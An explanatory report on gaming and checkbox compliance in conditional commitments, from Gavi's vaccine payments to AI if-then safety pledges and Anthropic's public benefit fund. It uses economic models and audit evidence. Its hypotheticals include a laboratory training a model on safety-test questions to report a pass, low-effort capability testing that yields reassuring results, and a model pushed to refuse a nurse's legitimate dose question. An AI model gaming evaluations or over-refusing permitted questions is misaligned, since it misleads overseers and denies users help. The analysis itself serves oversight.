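# Gaming and checkbox compliance in conditional commitments, from aid grants to AI compute and safety pledges

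## What a conditional commitment is and who decides that it was met

A conditional commitment is a promise to pay, grant access, act or hold back if a stated condition is met. Aid donors make such promises when they offer a government money for each additional child who finishes school, and investors do so when they release funds to a firm in stages. In artificial intelligence (AI), some developers have promised to stop work on a model if it proves dangerous in a stated way, and some funders and suppliers tie money or compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) to agreed steps. The condition is usually a milestone, which someone can report as reached or not reached.

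Conditional commitments are attractive because the promisor gives nothing until it sees results. But somebody has to decide whether the condition was met, and very often it is the party that benefits if it was. The promise can then lose its effect through gaming, in which the reporting party improves the reported figure without improving what the figure stands for, or through checkbox compliance, in which the party meets the letter of the condition without changing its practice. Few AI commitments have run long enough for anyone to measure how often this happens, but development aid, environmental regulation and public services have a much longer record.

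Suppose a donor wants fewer children to die of measles and offers to pay a district health office for vaccinations.

- The goal is what the donor actually wants: fewer deaths.
- The milestone stands in for the goal: 90% of the district's one-year-olds vaccinated by December.
- The measurement is the procedure that produces the number, such as a tally of doses by nurses or a survey of households.
- The reporter passes the number on. Here it is the health office.
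- The verifier checks the report. This may be an auditor, the donor's own staff, or nobody.
- The consequence is what the donor does next: it transfers the money or keeps it.

A district can reach 90% vaccination coverage and still have an outbreak, for instance because the vaccine spoiled in a warm storeroom. Some gap between milestone and goal is unavoidable, and it tends to widen once money depends on the number, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.

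One party can hold several of these roles. The health office employs the nurses who count, writes the report and receives the money. If the donor pays on the basis of the report alone, the office is in effect also the verifier, which is called self-verification. This can be innocent, since the people who do the work usually have the easiest access to the facts. But the donor then has no independent verification, meaning a check by someone whose income and standing do not depend on the result. The donor can also hold several roles. If it does its own counting, it has a reason to find that the district fell just short.

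### Principal and agent

Economists call the party that wants a result the principal, and the party it pays or trusts to produce that result the agent. The agent knows more than the principal about its own effort, and usually about how hard the job was. If a district misses its 90% target, it may not have tried hard enough, or floods may have closed the roads, and the donor in the capital cannot easily tell which. Tying payment to the result gives the agent a financial reason to try harder, which a flat payment does not, but it also means the agent can be paid less because of bad luck.

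A little arithmetic shows why the checking matters as much as the money. Let the reward be *W*, let honest effort cost *c*, and let effort reach the milestone with probability *p*. An agent that works and reports truthfully can expect *pW* − *c*. An agent that does nothing and claims success can expect *sW*, where *s* is the chance that a false claim gets through. Work is the better bargain only if

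(*p* − *s*)*W* > *c*.

With a reward of $1 million, a cost of $200,000 and an 80% chance of success, honest work is worth $600,000 on average, so lying pays better once more than 60% of false claims get through. If nobody checks, *s* is 1 and no reward is large enough to make honest work pay better, because raising the reward increases the payoff from lying by at least as much. The model leaves out conscience, reputation and penalties, which keep many real agents honest.

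The principal also has to choose what to pay for, and when. It can pay in advance for salaries and refrigerators, based on a plan, or wait and pay for results. *Evaluation of Payment by Results (PBR)* (2013), a study for the UK's Department for International Development (DFID), describes three elements of payment by results: the funder pays for results, the recipient chooses how to achieve them, and verification triggers the payment. Verification matters more when the recipient chooses the method, because a funder that has agreed not to supervise it has little to judge by except the verified number.

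A donor can pay afterwards for an activity rather than an outcome. The study cites a working definition under which money is conditional on "taking a measurable action or achieving a predetermined performance target", so a donor could pay against receipts for a training workshop that led to no vaccinations. DFID's study found that some schemes pay before anyone has verified the result, and that the incentive ranges from a minor bonus to the recipient's only funding. Names for these schemes also vary. This report uses "results-based financing" for any funding of which at least part arrives only after agreed results, whether the recipient is a government, a clinic or a firm.

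Commercial contracts can move between the two forms. The chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as the delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reached specified milestones. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that AMD paid $2.5 billion when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and that this sum counts against the commitment dollar for dollar. The first half of the money thus arrived ahead of its milestones, and only the second half still depends on them. AMD, the payer, also partly controls whether the milestones are met, because it has to deliver the chips.

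### Grants, pledges and if-then commitments

Who loses by a false report depends on the kind of commitment. In a grant, the funder loses a known sum of money, so it has a motive to check the report, and a good contract gives it the right to. In a voluntary pledge, the audience gives the promisor trust or forbearance instead of money. For example, a legislator holds off on a bill, or a researcher takes a job. OpenAI made such a pledge in 2023, when it promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had then secured to safety research. If a pledge like this is not kept, the loss is spread over many people, who may all lack the standing or the data to contest it.

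In an if-then commitment, an AI developer promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards will be in place or work will stop. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published a primer by someone who had helped develop the idea the year before. Participants at the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024 had explored similar ideas. By the time the primer appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a safety framework, which sets out a developer's risk thresholds and its response to them. Sixteen companies had announced that they would have something similar by the French AI summit in 2025. Part of the appeal was political. People who expected dangerous capabilities soon could sign the same text as people who never expected them, because the second group thought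 it would require little more than running some tests.

In the primer's worked example, the "if", or tripwire, is that a model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract this advice, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

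A grant recipient wants to report that it reached the milestone, but a developer under an if-then commitment would rather report that its model has not reached the tripwire, because reaching it brings expense and delay. Testers can't ask novices to build real weapons, so they mostly set simpler tasks, such as biology questions, and treat a poor score as evidence that the model is far from the tripwire. But a model that seems to lack a capability may show it under different prompts, after further training or with more tools. A tester who makes little effort can therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends giving skilled testers enough time and leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when the model is close to the capability but has not yet reached it.

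On the "then" side, the developer again has the usual temptation, to report that its safeguards are good enough. As a check, the primer describes red teaming, in which a dedicated team tries to elicit dangerous behaviour and certifies the safeguards only if it cannot. The team may come from outside the company, which would make it a verifier in the full sense.

The 2024 frameworks differed in how much they specified in advance. OpenAI's allowed the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or lower. Anthropic tied each set of capability thresholds to a level of security and misuse prevention, and promised to pause if it could not meet that level. Google DeepMind listed its thresholds and a range of safeguards but left itself to decide case by case which safeguards each threshold required, so an outsider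 could have learned that a Google model had reached a threshold without knowing what the company was committed to do.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

A more recent promise can be checked against all six parts. On 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began to trade, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of them to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The conditional part, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, was that the board could choose to give the fund another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rose by 50% from a baseline still to be announced. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the company had also not yet explained how it would calculate the milestones or whether the fund's stake had a ceiling.

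Anthropic defined the fund's goal broadly as public benefit. The fund might give to nonprofits or make payments directly to "specific populations", but it may not spend on lobbying or politics. The milestone, a higher valuation, shows that Anthropic can afford to give more, but it does not measure whether anyone outside the company is better off.

Measurement, the vaguest part of the commitment in October, is now the most clearly defined. Anthropic closed its public offering on 20 November at $83.00 a share (Anthropic, 2026). UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, gives that price as the baseline, so the first threshold is about $124.50. Anyone can look up the share price, so it hardly matters who reports or verifies it. Zinner gives the closing price that Friday as $88.91, which would have to rise another 40% to reach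 the threshold.

The choice of baseline made a large difference. Anthropic had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the fund's initial holding at 846,840,960 shares, a little under 5% of the total once every promised share is counted, which implies a company worth just over $1.5 trillion at $88.91 a share. Measured from the May valuation, the first threshold would have been about $1.45 trillion, and Anthropic would already have passed it, helped by the cash from the offering. The press accounts are less clear about the later steps. The second threshold is $186.75 if each 50% rise builds on the last, as Mint's phrase "each successive 50% rise" suggests, or $166 if each step adds half of the offer price.

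The consequence is left to the board. When the price reaches $124.50, the board "can opt to add up to another 2%", in Mint's words, so the directors choose whether to give and how much, and would break no promise by giving nothing. Zinner explains that three of the seven directors are elected by a general vote in which the founders hold 50.1%, and four by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees choose their own successors. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary and that its shares carry no vote while it holds them. Anthropic therefore makes the promise, decides whether to act on it and owns the recipient, while the public, for whose benefit the fund exists, has no role.

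Putting shares in the fund also does not mean the money has been spent. According to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, a limited liability company, the form Anthropic chose, has weaker disclosure duties than a charitable foundation and need not distribute 5% of its assets each year as a foundation must. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the agency that the move "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". However, the first 5% did not depend on any rise in value, and at the November price it was worth about $75 billion. Anthropic also has some reason to move the shares on to a public charity, because it can claim a tax deduction only once it does so. It has also promised a public-benefit report, though it will write the report itself.

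### Failure, breach, gaming and checkbox compliance

The board could decline to add shares at $124.50 without breaking the terms, though critics would probably call it a broken promise. Four other outcomes are also easy to confuse. A foundation might grant a laboratory compute in quarterly tranches, releasing each one when the laboratory reports that its newest model has passed an agreed set of safety tests and that an internal panel has reviewed the results.

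- **Honest failure:** The laboratory runs the tests, finds that the model fails a third of them, reports this and goes without its tranche.
- **Open breach:** The laboratory announces that it will skip this quarter's tests to make a launch date, and uses the compute it already holds for the launch.
- **Gaming:** The laboratory trains the model on the test questions and reports a pass, although the model behaves no more safely than before.
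- **Checkbox compliance:** The model passes and the panel meets as required, for ten minutes, a week after managers have irrevocably fixed the release.

The first two cases look like trouble to the foundation, and the last two look like success. If it treats every missed tranche as misconduct, it penalises the laboratory that told the truth and gives it a reason to train on the questions next time. The hidden problems in the last two cases need different checks. An outside tester with fresh questions could expose the gaming in the third case but would find nothing wrong in the fourth, where the model really did pass and every line of the report is true. To discover that the review was a formality, someone would have to compare the date of the panel's meeting with the date of the decision, or ask the panel's members what they had the power to stop.

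## Why a rewarded measure stops tracking its goal

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. There are several ways to measure money, and each country tended to choose the measure that had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Problems of monetary management*, a paper on the British case, Goodhart (1975) remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

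In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account published by a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He did not mean it as a theory. The oil shock and a property crash had disturbed the economy, so it was unsurprising that some measures broke down, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. He also points out that an authority that has set a target often wants to show success, so it may ignore manipulation of the figure by the people it regulates, even when it sees it happening.

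Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularities the law describes are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In the measles example, a nurse's tally of doses may closely follow the true number of vaccinated children for years while the office uses it only to reorder vaccine. A donor cannot infer from those years how accurate the tally will be once the district's income depends on it.

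The American social psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evidence on schools, police forces and government offices. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he set out what he called "pessimistic laws". The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He took his evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

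One of his cases, from Texarkana, is close to results-based financing. Contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to specific items on the final test. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied that they had delivered the agreed goal, a higher score on that test. In another case, officials judged police departments by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Some officers failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crimes. Some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed. These practices distorted both the clearance rate and the administration of justice.

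Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones, and Campbell thought they were right. Jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, the number of safeguards is a poor guide to a figure's accuracy unless one also knows what people could gain by changing it.

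Goodhart's statement predicts that a relationship once useful for prediction will stop being useful. Campbell's also predicts damage to the activity being measured, as when teachers drop everything that is not on the test. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits the best-known paraphrase, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997). Her version is easier to remember than the originals, but it presents a tendency as a certainty, when plenty of targets remain fairly good measures.

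How badly a measure fails depends partly on how large the gap between measure and goal can become. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur. The paper separates a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long. Suppose a donor funds the clinics with the best reports. If no clinic can overstate its results by more than 5%, the top-ranked clinics will mostly be good ones. If a few can overstate them tenfold, those few will fill the top of the list. The donor seldom knows in advance which situation it is in. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes the same point about AI training,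 where nobody can locate beforehand the point at which the measure fails.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms that people often confuse. In their model, a regulator (the principal in this report) has a goal *G* that it cannot observe. It instead acts on a proxy *M* and accepts only cases where *M* is at least some level *c*, which is how a milestone works.

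**Regressional** failure occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. Suppose a funder renews its grants to the ten highest-scoring of a hundred clinics. Some are excellent, and some had a lucky year or a generous assessor. If quality and noise are both normally distributed and vary by the same amount, a clinic that scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points above it in quality.

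*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this variant is the easiest to beat, since a funder can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the one variant that cannot be avoided. Both are right. The funder can correct its expectations, and so avoid promising its board a 20-point improvement. But discounting every score by the same proportion does not change the ranking, so the funder still cannot pick out the ten best clinics.

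In the **extremal** case, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. An AI developer might pledge that its model will refuse a rising share of dangerous requests on a fixed test. Going from 50% to 90% probably makes the model safer. To get from 99% to 100%, the developer may have to train the model to refuse anything that resembles a dangerous request, including a nurse's question about a fatal dose. Users then move to a less careful product, even though the developer kept its pledge and may have acted in good faith.

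Manheim and Garrabrant trace this to two causes. The principal may have simplified the relationship, for example by fitting a straight line to one that curves outside the observed range. Or the relationship itself may change at some point, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can register and its readings are too low. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to foresee than the regressional one, because the change can be abrupt and come without any sign in the ordinary data.

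In the **causal** case, the principal's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A donor notices that clinics with complete patient records give better care, because well-run clinics do both. It then sends a clerk to complete the records at every clinic. The new records are accurate and useful, but the donor can no longer use them to tell which clinics are well run. This can happen even to a principal that understands the system perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a builder who uses a good model of wind speeds to place windmills, but puts up so many that they slow the wind.

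In an **adversarial** failure, an agent with its own goals causes the measure to stop tracking the principal's goal. Sometimes the principal doesn't reward the figure itself and only uses it to select among agents. For example, a foundation might give compute to the laboratories with the most safety publications. A laboratory that wants the chips for a commercial product can then favour product research that it can also publish as safety work. In other cases the principal pays for the figure directly, as Gavi, the international vaccine fund, did when it paid governments for each additional child they reported as immunised. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case the cobra effect, after a probably legendary bounty on snakes in colonial India that led people to breed them.

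An agent can also raise a rewarded measure just by choosing which cases to take. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff made real placements, but they concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, a practice known as creaming.

Regressional, extremal and causal failures can occur without bad intent and even when every report is truthful, so an audit that checks only for lies will miss them. An adversarial failure requires an agent whose goals differ from the principal's, but it doesn't require malice. An employment officer who takes the easy cases may think he is doing the job as his manager defined it. Several mechanisms often operate together. For example, a clinic may top the ranking because it was good, had some luck and rounded its figures up.

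### Work that nobody measures

Paying an agent for a measured result can lead it to act in ways the principal regrets, even when the agent reports truthfully and the measure has no noise. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage when economic theory recommended paying for performance. In their main example, a school can test students' basic skills fairly well, but not their curiosity or creative thinking. Because teachers have limited time, a bonus for test scores gives them a reason to work harder, but also to spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

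In their model the agent divides its effort among tasks, and the principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises in proportion to measured performance. When there are two tasks and the principal can measure only one, the best bonus rate *a* can be written in slightly simplified notation as

*a* = (*v*₁ − *dv*₂) / (1 + *R*).

Here *v*₁ is the value to the principal of a bit more effort on the measured task, and *v*₂ is the value of a bit more on the unmeasured one. *d* is the amount of effort the agent takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one. *R* is a risk term that grows with the noise in the measure and with the agent's dislike of uncertain income, and it is zero for an agent that does not mind risk.

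Imagine a district health office whose nurses both vaccinate children and advise mothers on feeding. The donor can count doses but not good advice. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit, the nurses do not mind risk, and each extra unit of vaccination takes half a unit from advice, the best bonus for vaccination is 0.5 per unit. That is half of what a donor would offer if it considered only vaccines. If advice is worth 2 per unit, the best bonus is zero. Above that, it is negative, which would mean charging the office for vaccinating children. If instead mothers who come for a vaccine stay for advice, so that more of one task makes the other easier, the donor should pay more than 1 per unit.

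In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a building contractor, the homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality shifts all of the contractor's effort to finishing on time, which makes the job worthless to the homeowner. The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and punctuality is easy to measure.

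This depends on some strong assumptions. The job must have no value without the unmeasured work, and effort must move freely between tasks. The agent must also be willing to do some work without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. A donor can't rely on that last assumption when nobody at an office turns up to work. A bonus for vaccination may then be a clear gain, even if it crowds out some advice. The case for weak incentives is strongest where the agent already does a fair amount of valuable work that nobody measures. A safety team at an AI company may be an example, if much of its value comes from noticing problems that nobody asked it to look for.

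Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to keep a strong bonus. The principal can monitor quality separately, as factories that pay by the piece often do. It can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with a large bonus and the rest to another on a fixed wage. In the district, one team of nurses would vaccinate and another would advise.

### A small model of false reporting

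So far the agent has chosen where to work, but it may also be able to raise the figure without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out in a note that if manipulating the measure wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the extra genuine work. The following model only illustrates that trade-off, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A clinic produces *e* units of real results and adds *m* units of false ones. The donor sees only the total and pays *b* for each reported unit. Real results cost the clinic *e*²/2, so each further unit is harder to produce than the last. False results cost it *km*²/2. This covers the trouble of inventing patients and making the books agree, and a larger *k* means that falsification is harder. An auditor detects a false unit with probability *p*, which in this model is the chance of detection and no longer the chance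 of success. The clinic then pays a penalty *F*, including any money it has to give back. Its expected payoff is

*b*(*e* + *m*) − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2 − *pFm*.

The clinic keeps adding real results as long as the next one brings in more than it costs. The next unit brings in *b* and costs about *e*, so the clinic stops at *e* = *b*. The next false unit also brings in *b*, but costs *km* in trouble and *pF* in expected penalties. The clinic therefore stops at

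*m* = (*b* − *pF*)/*k*,

or at zero if that number is negative, because then even the first false unit loses money. With *k* = 2 the results are as follows.

| Payment per unit (*b*) | Expected penalty (*pF*) | Real results (*e*) | False results (*m*) | False share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
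| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |

With no checks, the false share of the report is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* measures how hard the report is to falsify. When *k* is 2, a third of the report is false. The share depends only on *k*, so if the donor pays less, the total reported falls but the false share stays the same.

Once there are checks, the share of results that are false depends on the size of the payment. With an expected penalty of 0.5, doubling the payment from 1 to 2 doubles the real results but triples the false ones, so the false share rises from 20% to 27%. The donor's bill, before penalties, more than quadruples, from 1.25 to 5.5. An expected penalty of 1 stops all falsification when the donor pays 1 per unit, but not when it pays 2. A donor that doubles its payment also has to double the expected penalty to keep the false share the same. It can do so by auditing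 more often, raising the fine, or finding auditors who are more willing to report what they see, which was the aim of a trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

In the model, real results do not change when the donor adds checks, because producing false results does not make real ones harder to produce. If the same staff treat patients and report fake ones, checks would also free some of their time for treatment, and the benefit of auditing would be larger than the table shows.

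We can also use the model to answer the question in Holmstrom and Milgrom's note. Suppose each real unit is worth 1 to the donor, and payments and penalties only transfer money, so the only real losses are the cost of the work and the effort wasted on falsification. The payment that leaves donor and clinic best off together is then 0.67 per unit with no checks, 0.83 with an expected penalty of 0.5, and 1 with an expected penalty of 1. Although these figures leave out the cost of audits, they show why a donor with weak verification should be cautious about paying a lot per unit, and why better verification makes a stronger incentive worthwhile.

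### All-or-nothing rewards

Many conditional commitments have a threshold instead of a price per unit. The district gets its money at 90% coverage and nothing at 89%. Suppose the agent has finished its real work and is short of the threshold by an amount *g*. It can fill the gap with *g* false units and collect the whole reward *B*. It gains by claiming success if

*B* > *kg*²/2 + *pFg*.

With *k* = 2, a reward of 1 and no checks, the agent gains by using false units to close any gap smaller than 1. An expected penalty of 0.5 per false unit lowers that limit to about 0.78, and an expected penalty of 1 lowers it to about 0.62. In the table, the same penalty of 1 stopped falsification entirely when each unit paid 1. It does not here, because a very small lie earns the entire reward. As *g* approaches zero, the right-hand side also approaches zero, so an agent that has only just missed will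 always gain by claiming success, however high the penalty per unit. To deter it, the principal needs a penalty *D* for making any false claim at all, with *pD* at least as large as *B*. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, *D* must be at least ten times the reward.

The same condition explains why reports bunch at a threshold. An agent far short of the threshold would lose more by lying than it would gain, so it reports the truth. An agent slightly short reports exactly the threshold, because exaggerating further would add to its losses without earning anything more. Suppose there is one district at every whole percentage of true coverage from 75 to 98, the threshold is 90%, and districts gain by lying if they are no more than 8 points short. The districts at 82 to 89 all report 90, as does the district that really reached it. A chart of the reports would show one district at each figure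 from 75 to 81, none from 82 to 89, nine at 90, and one at each figure from 91 to 98.

This pattern would give an auditor good reason to look closer, but it wouldn't prove that any reports were false, because honest districts also bunch at the threshold. An office at 88% in November may send its nurses door to door until it reaches 90%, then return them to other duties, and its report would be accurate. Telling the two explanations apart requires comparing the reports with a separate source, such as a household survey. The threshold also gives a district stuck at 60% no financial reason to vaccinate one more child, because it has no prospect of getting the money.

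Like the earlier comparison of honest work with lying, this model leaves out conscience and reputation. A developer caught misreporting a safety test may lose customers and staff, which has the same effect as a larger *F*. But a developer whose rivals are all under suspicion may have little reputation to protect.

The model assumes that lying is the only source of error in the measurements. Real tallies also contain honest mistakes, which an auditor may take for fraud. A heavy penalty then falls on some truthful clinics, and the more cautious of them may refuse to take part. Measurement error matters most near a threshold, where a two-point survey error can decide whether a district gets everything or nothing.

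Finally, the clinic and the donor in the model deal with each other only once. If they expect to keep working together, the clinic may report more truthfully to avoid losing future grants. But the donor may also set a higher target after the clinic reports an excellent year, which gives the clinic some reason to report less than it achieved.

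## How self-reported results are inflated

The clinic model used a single number, *m*, for all false results. Real agents inflate their results in several ways, and an auditor looking for one can easily miss the others. Suppose the donor now pays the measles district $20 for each child it vaccinates above its base-year total. In the base year, its nurses vaccinated 8,000 of 10,000 one-year-olds.

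The crudest method is to report a false count. A nurse records doses that no child received, or someone higher up adds them, as when a district clerk fills in a missing clinic report with a generous guess.

The office can also gain by lowering its baseline. If it reports only 7,000 vaccinated children for the base year, it earns $20,000 in every later year without vaccinating any more children. Its later reports are all true, so an auditor who checks only the current year will find nothing wrong. The office may also get a low baseline without lying, by persuading the donor to use a year when floods closed the roads. Sellers of forest carbon credits gain from a high baseline, which in their case is a forecast of deforestation.

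The office can also inflate its results without altering the tally, by redefining what it counts. It might count children as vaccinated after one dose of a three-dose vaccine. If the target is a coverage rate, it can instead lower the population figure. With 8,000 children vaccinated, coverage is 80% of a population of 10,000 but almost 91% if that figure is revised to 8,800.

Campbell saw staff in the employment office choosing easy cases. Nurses doing the same would work through the villages along the main road and skip the remote ones. They would give every dose they reported, but the donor would save fewer lives than it expected.

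An office can also move results across a deadline. If it is short of its target in December, it can record doses given in early January under the old year, though it then starts the new year behind and may have to do the same again. If the donor measures only during a week known in advance, the office can fill its clinics with staff for that week.

Some agents hold back output so that next year's target stays low. Soviet planners based each target on the previous year's output, which punished managers who beat the plan by a wide margin. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes a remark from 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The factory's report may be accurate, but it leads the planner to underestimate how much the factory could have produced.

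Finally, an agent can create the problem it is paid to remove. This is much easier for a chemical plant that earns money by destroying its own waste gas than for a health office, which could do little more than let vaccination lapse before the scheme begins.

### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

Gavi, the vaccine fund, ran a scheme much like the district example, but for whole countries. Under its immunisation services support, Gavi gave each government money to invest for the first two years. From the third year, it paid the government $20 for each infant above a baseline number who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis.

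The number came from the government's own records. Clinics tallied their doses and reported them to a district officer, who sent totals to the capital. Officials there compiled a yearly report for the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's fund. Gavi later explained that its board chose these administrative figures in 2000 because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own systems instead of building parallel ones.

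Lim, Stein and colleagues at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation compared the official figures with household surveys in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (2008). They estimated the trend in coverage for 193 countries between 1986 and 2006 from survey records, supplemented by other survey results and administrative data. They then tested whether the gap between official and survey-based coverage was related to Gavi's payments, and found that the payments significantly increased it. Their analysis controlled for country and year, so the result was not due to countries that had always exaggerated by the same amount or to years in which every country exaggerated more.

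Up to 2006, the 51 countries in the scheme officially reported 13.9 million additional immunised children. The estimate from surveys was 7.4 million, with an uncertainty interval of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the countries would have earned about $150 million ($115 million to $184 million) based on the survey estimate, but Gavi had disbursed $290 million.

The exaggeration varied widely between countries. According to Lim and colleagues, six countries overstated the number of additional children by a factor of four, ten by a factor of more than two, and 23 by a factor of less than two, while eight understated it. (These groups omit four of the 51 countries.) In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100% and survey coverage was about 50%.

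Over-reporting predated Gavi, however. Between Gavi's launch and 2006, official coverage worldwide rose from 81% to 90%, while survey-based coverage rose from 69% to 74%. The gap was already 12 percentage points before Gavi had paid for any children, and it grew to 16. Lim and colleagues also found large gaps during an earlier international campaign that set coverage targets.

### What Gavi's audits tested

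Gavi had expected some misreporting and required an audit before it paid rewards. WHO designed the audit, and independent companies chosen by open tender carried it out. In each country, two outside consultants worked for two weeks with two members of the national immunisation staff. They drew four districts at random, with a higher chance of selection for those that reported more doses, and then drew six health units in each district.

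*The immunization data quality audit*, by Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues, explains the calculation. Auditors recounted the doses in health units' paper records and divided the total by the number the district office had on file for those units. They then corrected for any difference between the district's file and the figure in the capital. For example, if the units' papers show 850 doses and the district's file shows 1,000 for those units, the result is 85%. If the capital has 5% more doses on record for the whole district than the district does, the result falls to about 81%. A country's score, called its verification factor, was the weighted average of its districts' results, and the country needed 80% to pass.

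*The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, by Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, reports on 47 audits in 41 countries between 2002 and 2005. Twenty-one countries failed their first audit. Six of those had a second audit two or three years later and all improved, Burkina Faso from 58% to 96% and Madagascar from 58% to 100%. So the audits were more than a formality, and some governments did spend money on better records after failing. But only Madagascar's improvement was large enough to rule out sampling error.

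The audits still could not close the gap that the surveys revealed, mainly because they only compared written records with each other. If a nurse recorded an invented dose on the tally sheet, the auditors would count it as verified. They did not visit families to ask whether their children had been vaccinated. Guinea's second audit, for 2003, traced 95% of reported doses, yet Lim and colleagues name Guinea among the six countries where the gap was particularly wide.

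The samples were also small. Kenya's first audit gave a score of 50%, with a confidence interval from 8% to 91%, so the auditors could not tell whether Kenya was above or below the pass mark. In nine audits, the auditors could not reach more than a fifth of districts because of insecurity or terrain. In Yemen, they could not reach 55%.

The pass mark was also weak because it applied to all the doses a country reported, while Gavi paid only for the increase. A country that vaccinates 100,000 infants every year could start reporting 125,000. Auditors would be able to trace 80% of the doses, so the country would pass and could collect $500,000 for 25,000 additional infants whom nobody vaccinated.

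### The replies, and the evidence of real gains

Gavi welcomed the IHME study when it appeared in December 2008. It suspended further payments under the scheme, invited the head of IHME to join a task team that was already reviewing its data, and pointed out that the study found no misuse of funds. It also argued that household surveys tend to give lower coverage figures than WHO and UNICEF estimates, perhaps because mothers have to remember which vaccines their children received.

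Mothers' poor memory could well explain part of the difference in the level of coverage, but it explains the difference in growth less well. The surveys would have to miss nearly half of all vaccinated children to show an increase of 7.4 million if the true increase were 13.9 million. Poor memory also doesn't explain why the gap widened when the payments began.

Gavi's second reply, *Immunisation services support ISS update*, compared the fund's payments with what it would have paid using WHO and UNICEF estimates. It found that Gavi may have overpaid eight countries by a total of $30 million to $40 million and underpaid three others by a total of about $1.5 million. Gavi objected that IHME had included two countries that never received a reward, ignored some of the uncertainty in its models, and mixed the initial investment grants with the later rewards.

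The last objection is a good one. Some of the $290 million was never meant to depend on the number of children, so the $140 million difference overstates how much Gavi overpaid in rewards. But the objection does not affect the gap between 13.9 and 7.4 million children. Gavi's own estimate is probably too low, because the WHO and UNICEF figures draw partly on the same government reports. Both sides agreed that Gavi had paid some governments for children they had not vaccinated, but disagreed about how many.

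WHO and UNICEF stood by their coverage estimates. But in a letter to the journal the next month, *Measurement of immunisation coverage*, Burton, Neil and colleagues (2009) accepted on the agencies' behalf that countries need to check routine reports periodically against surveys.

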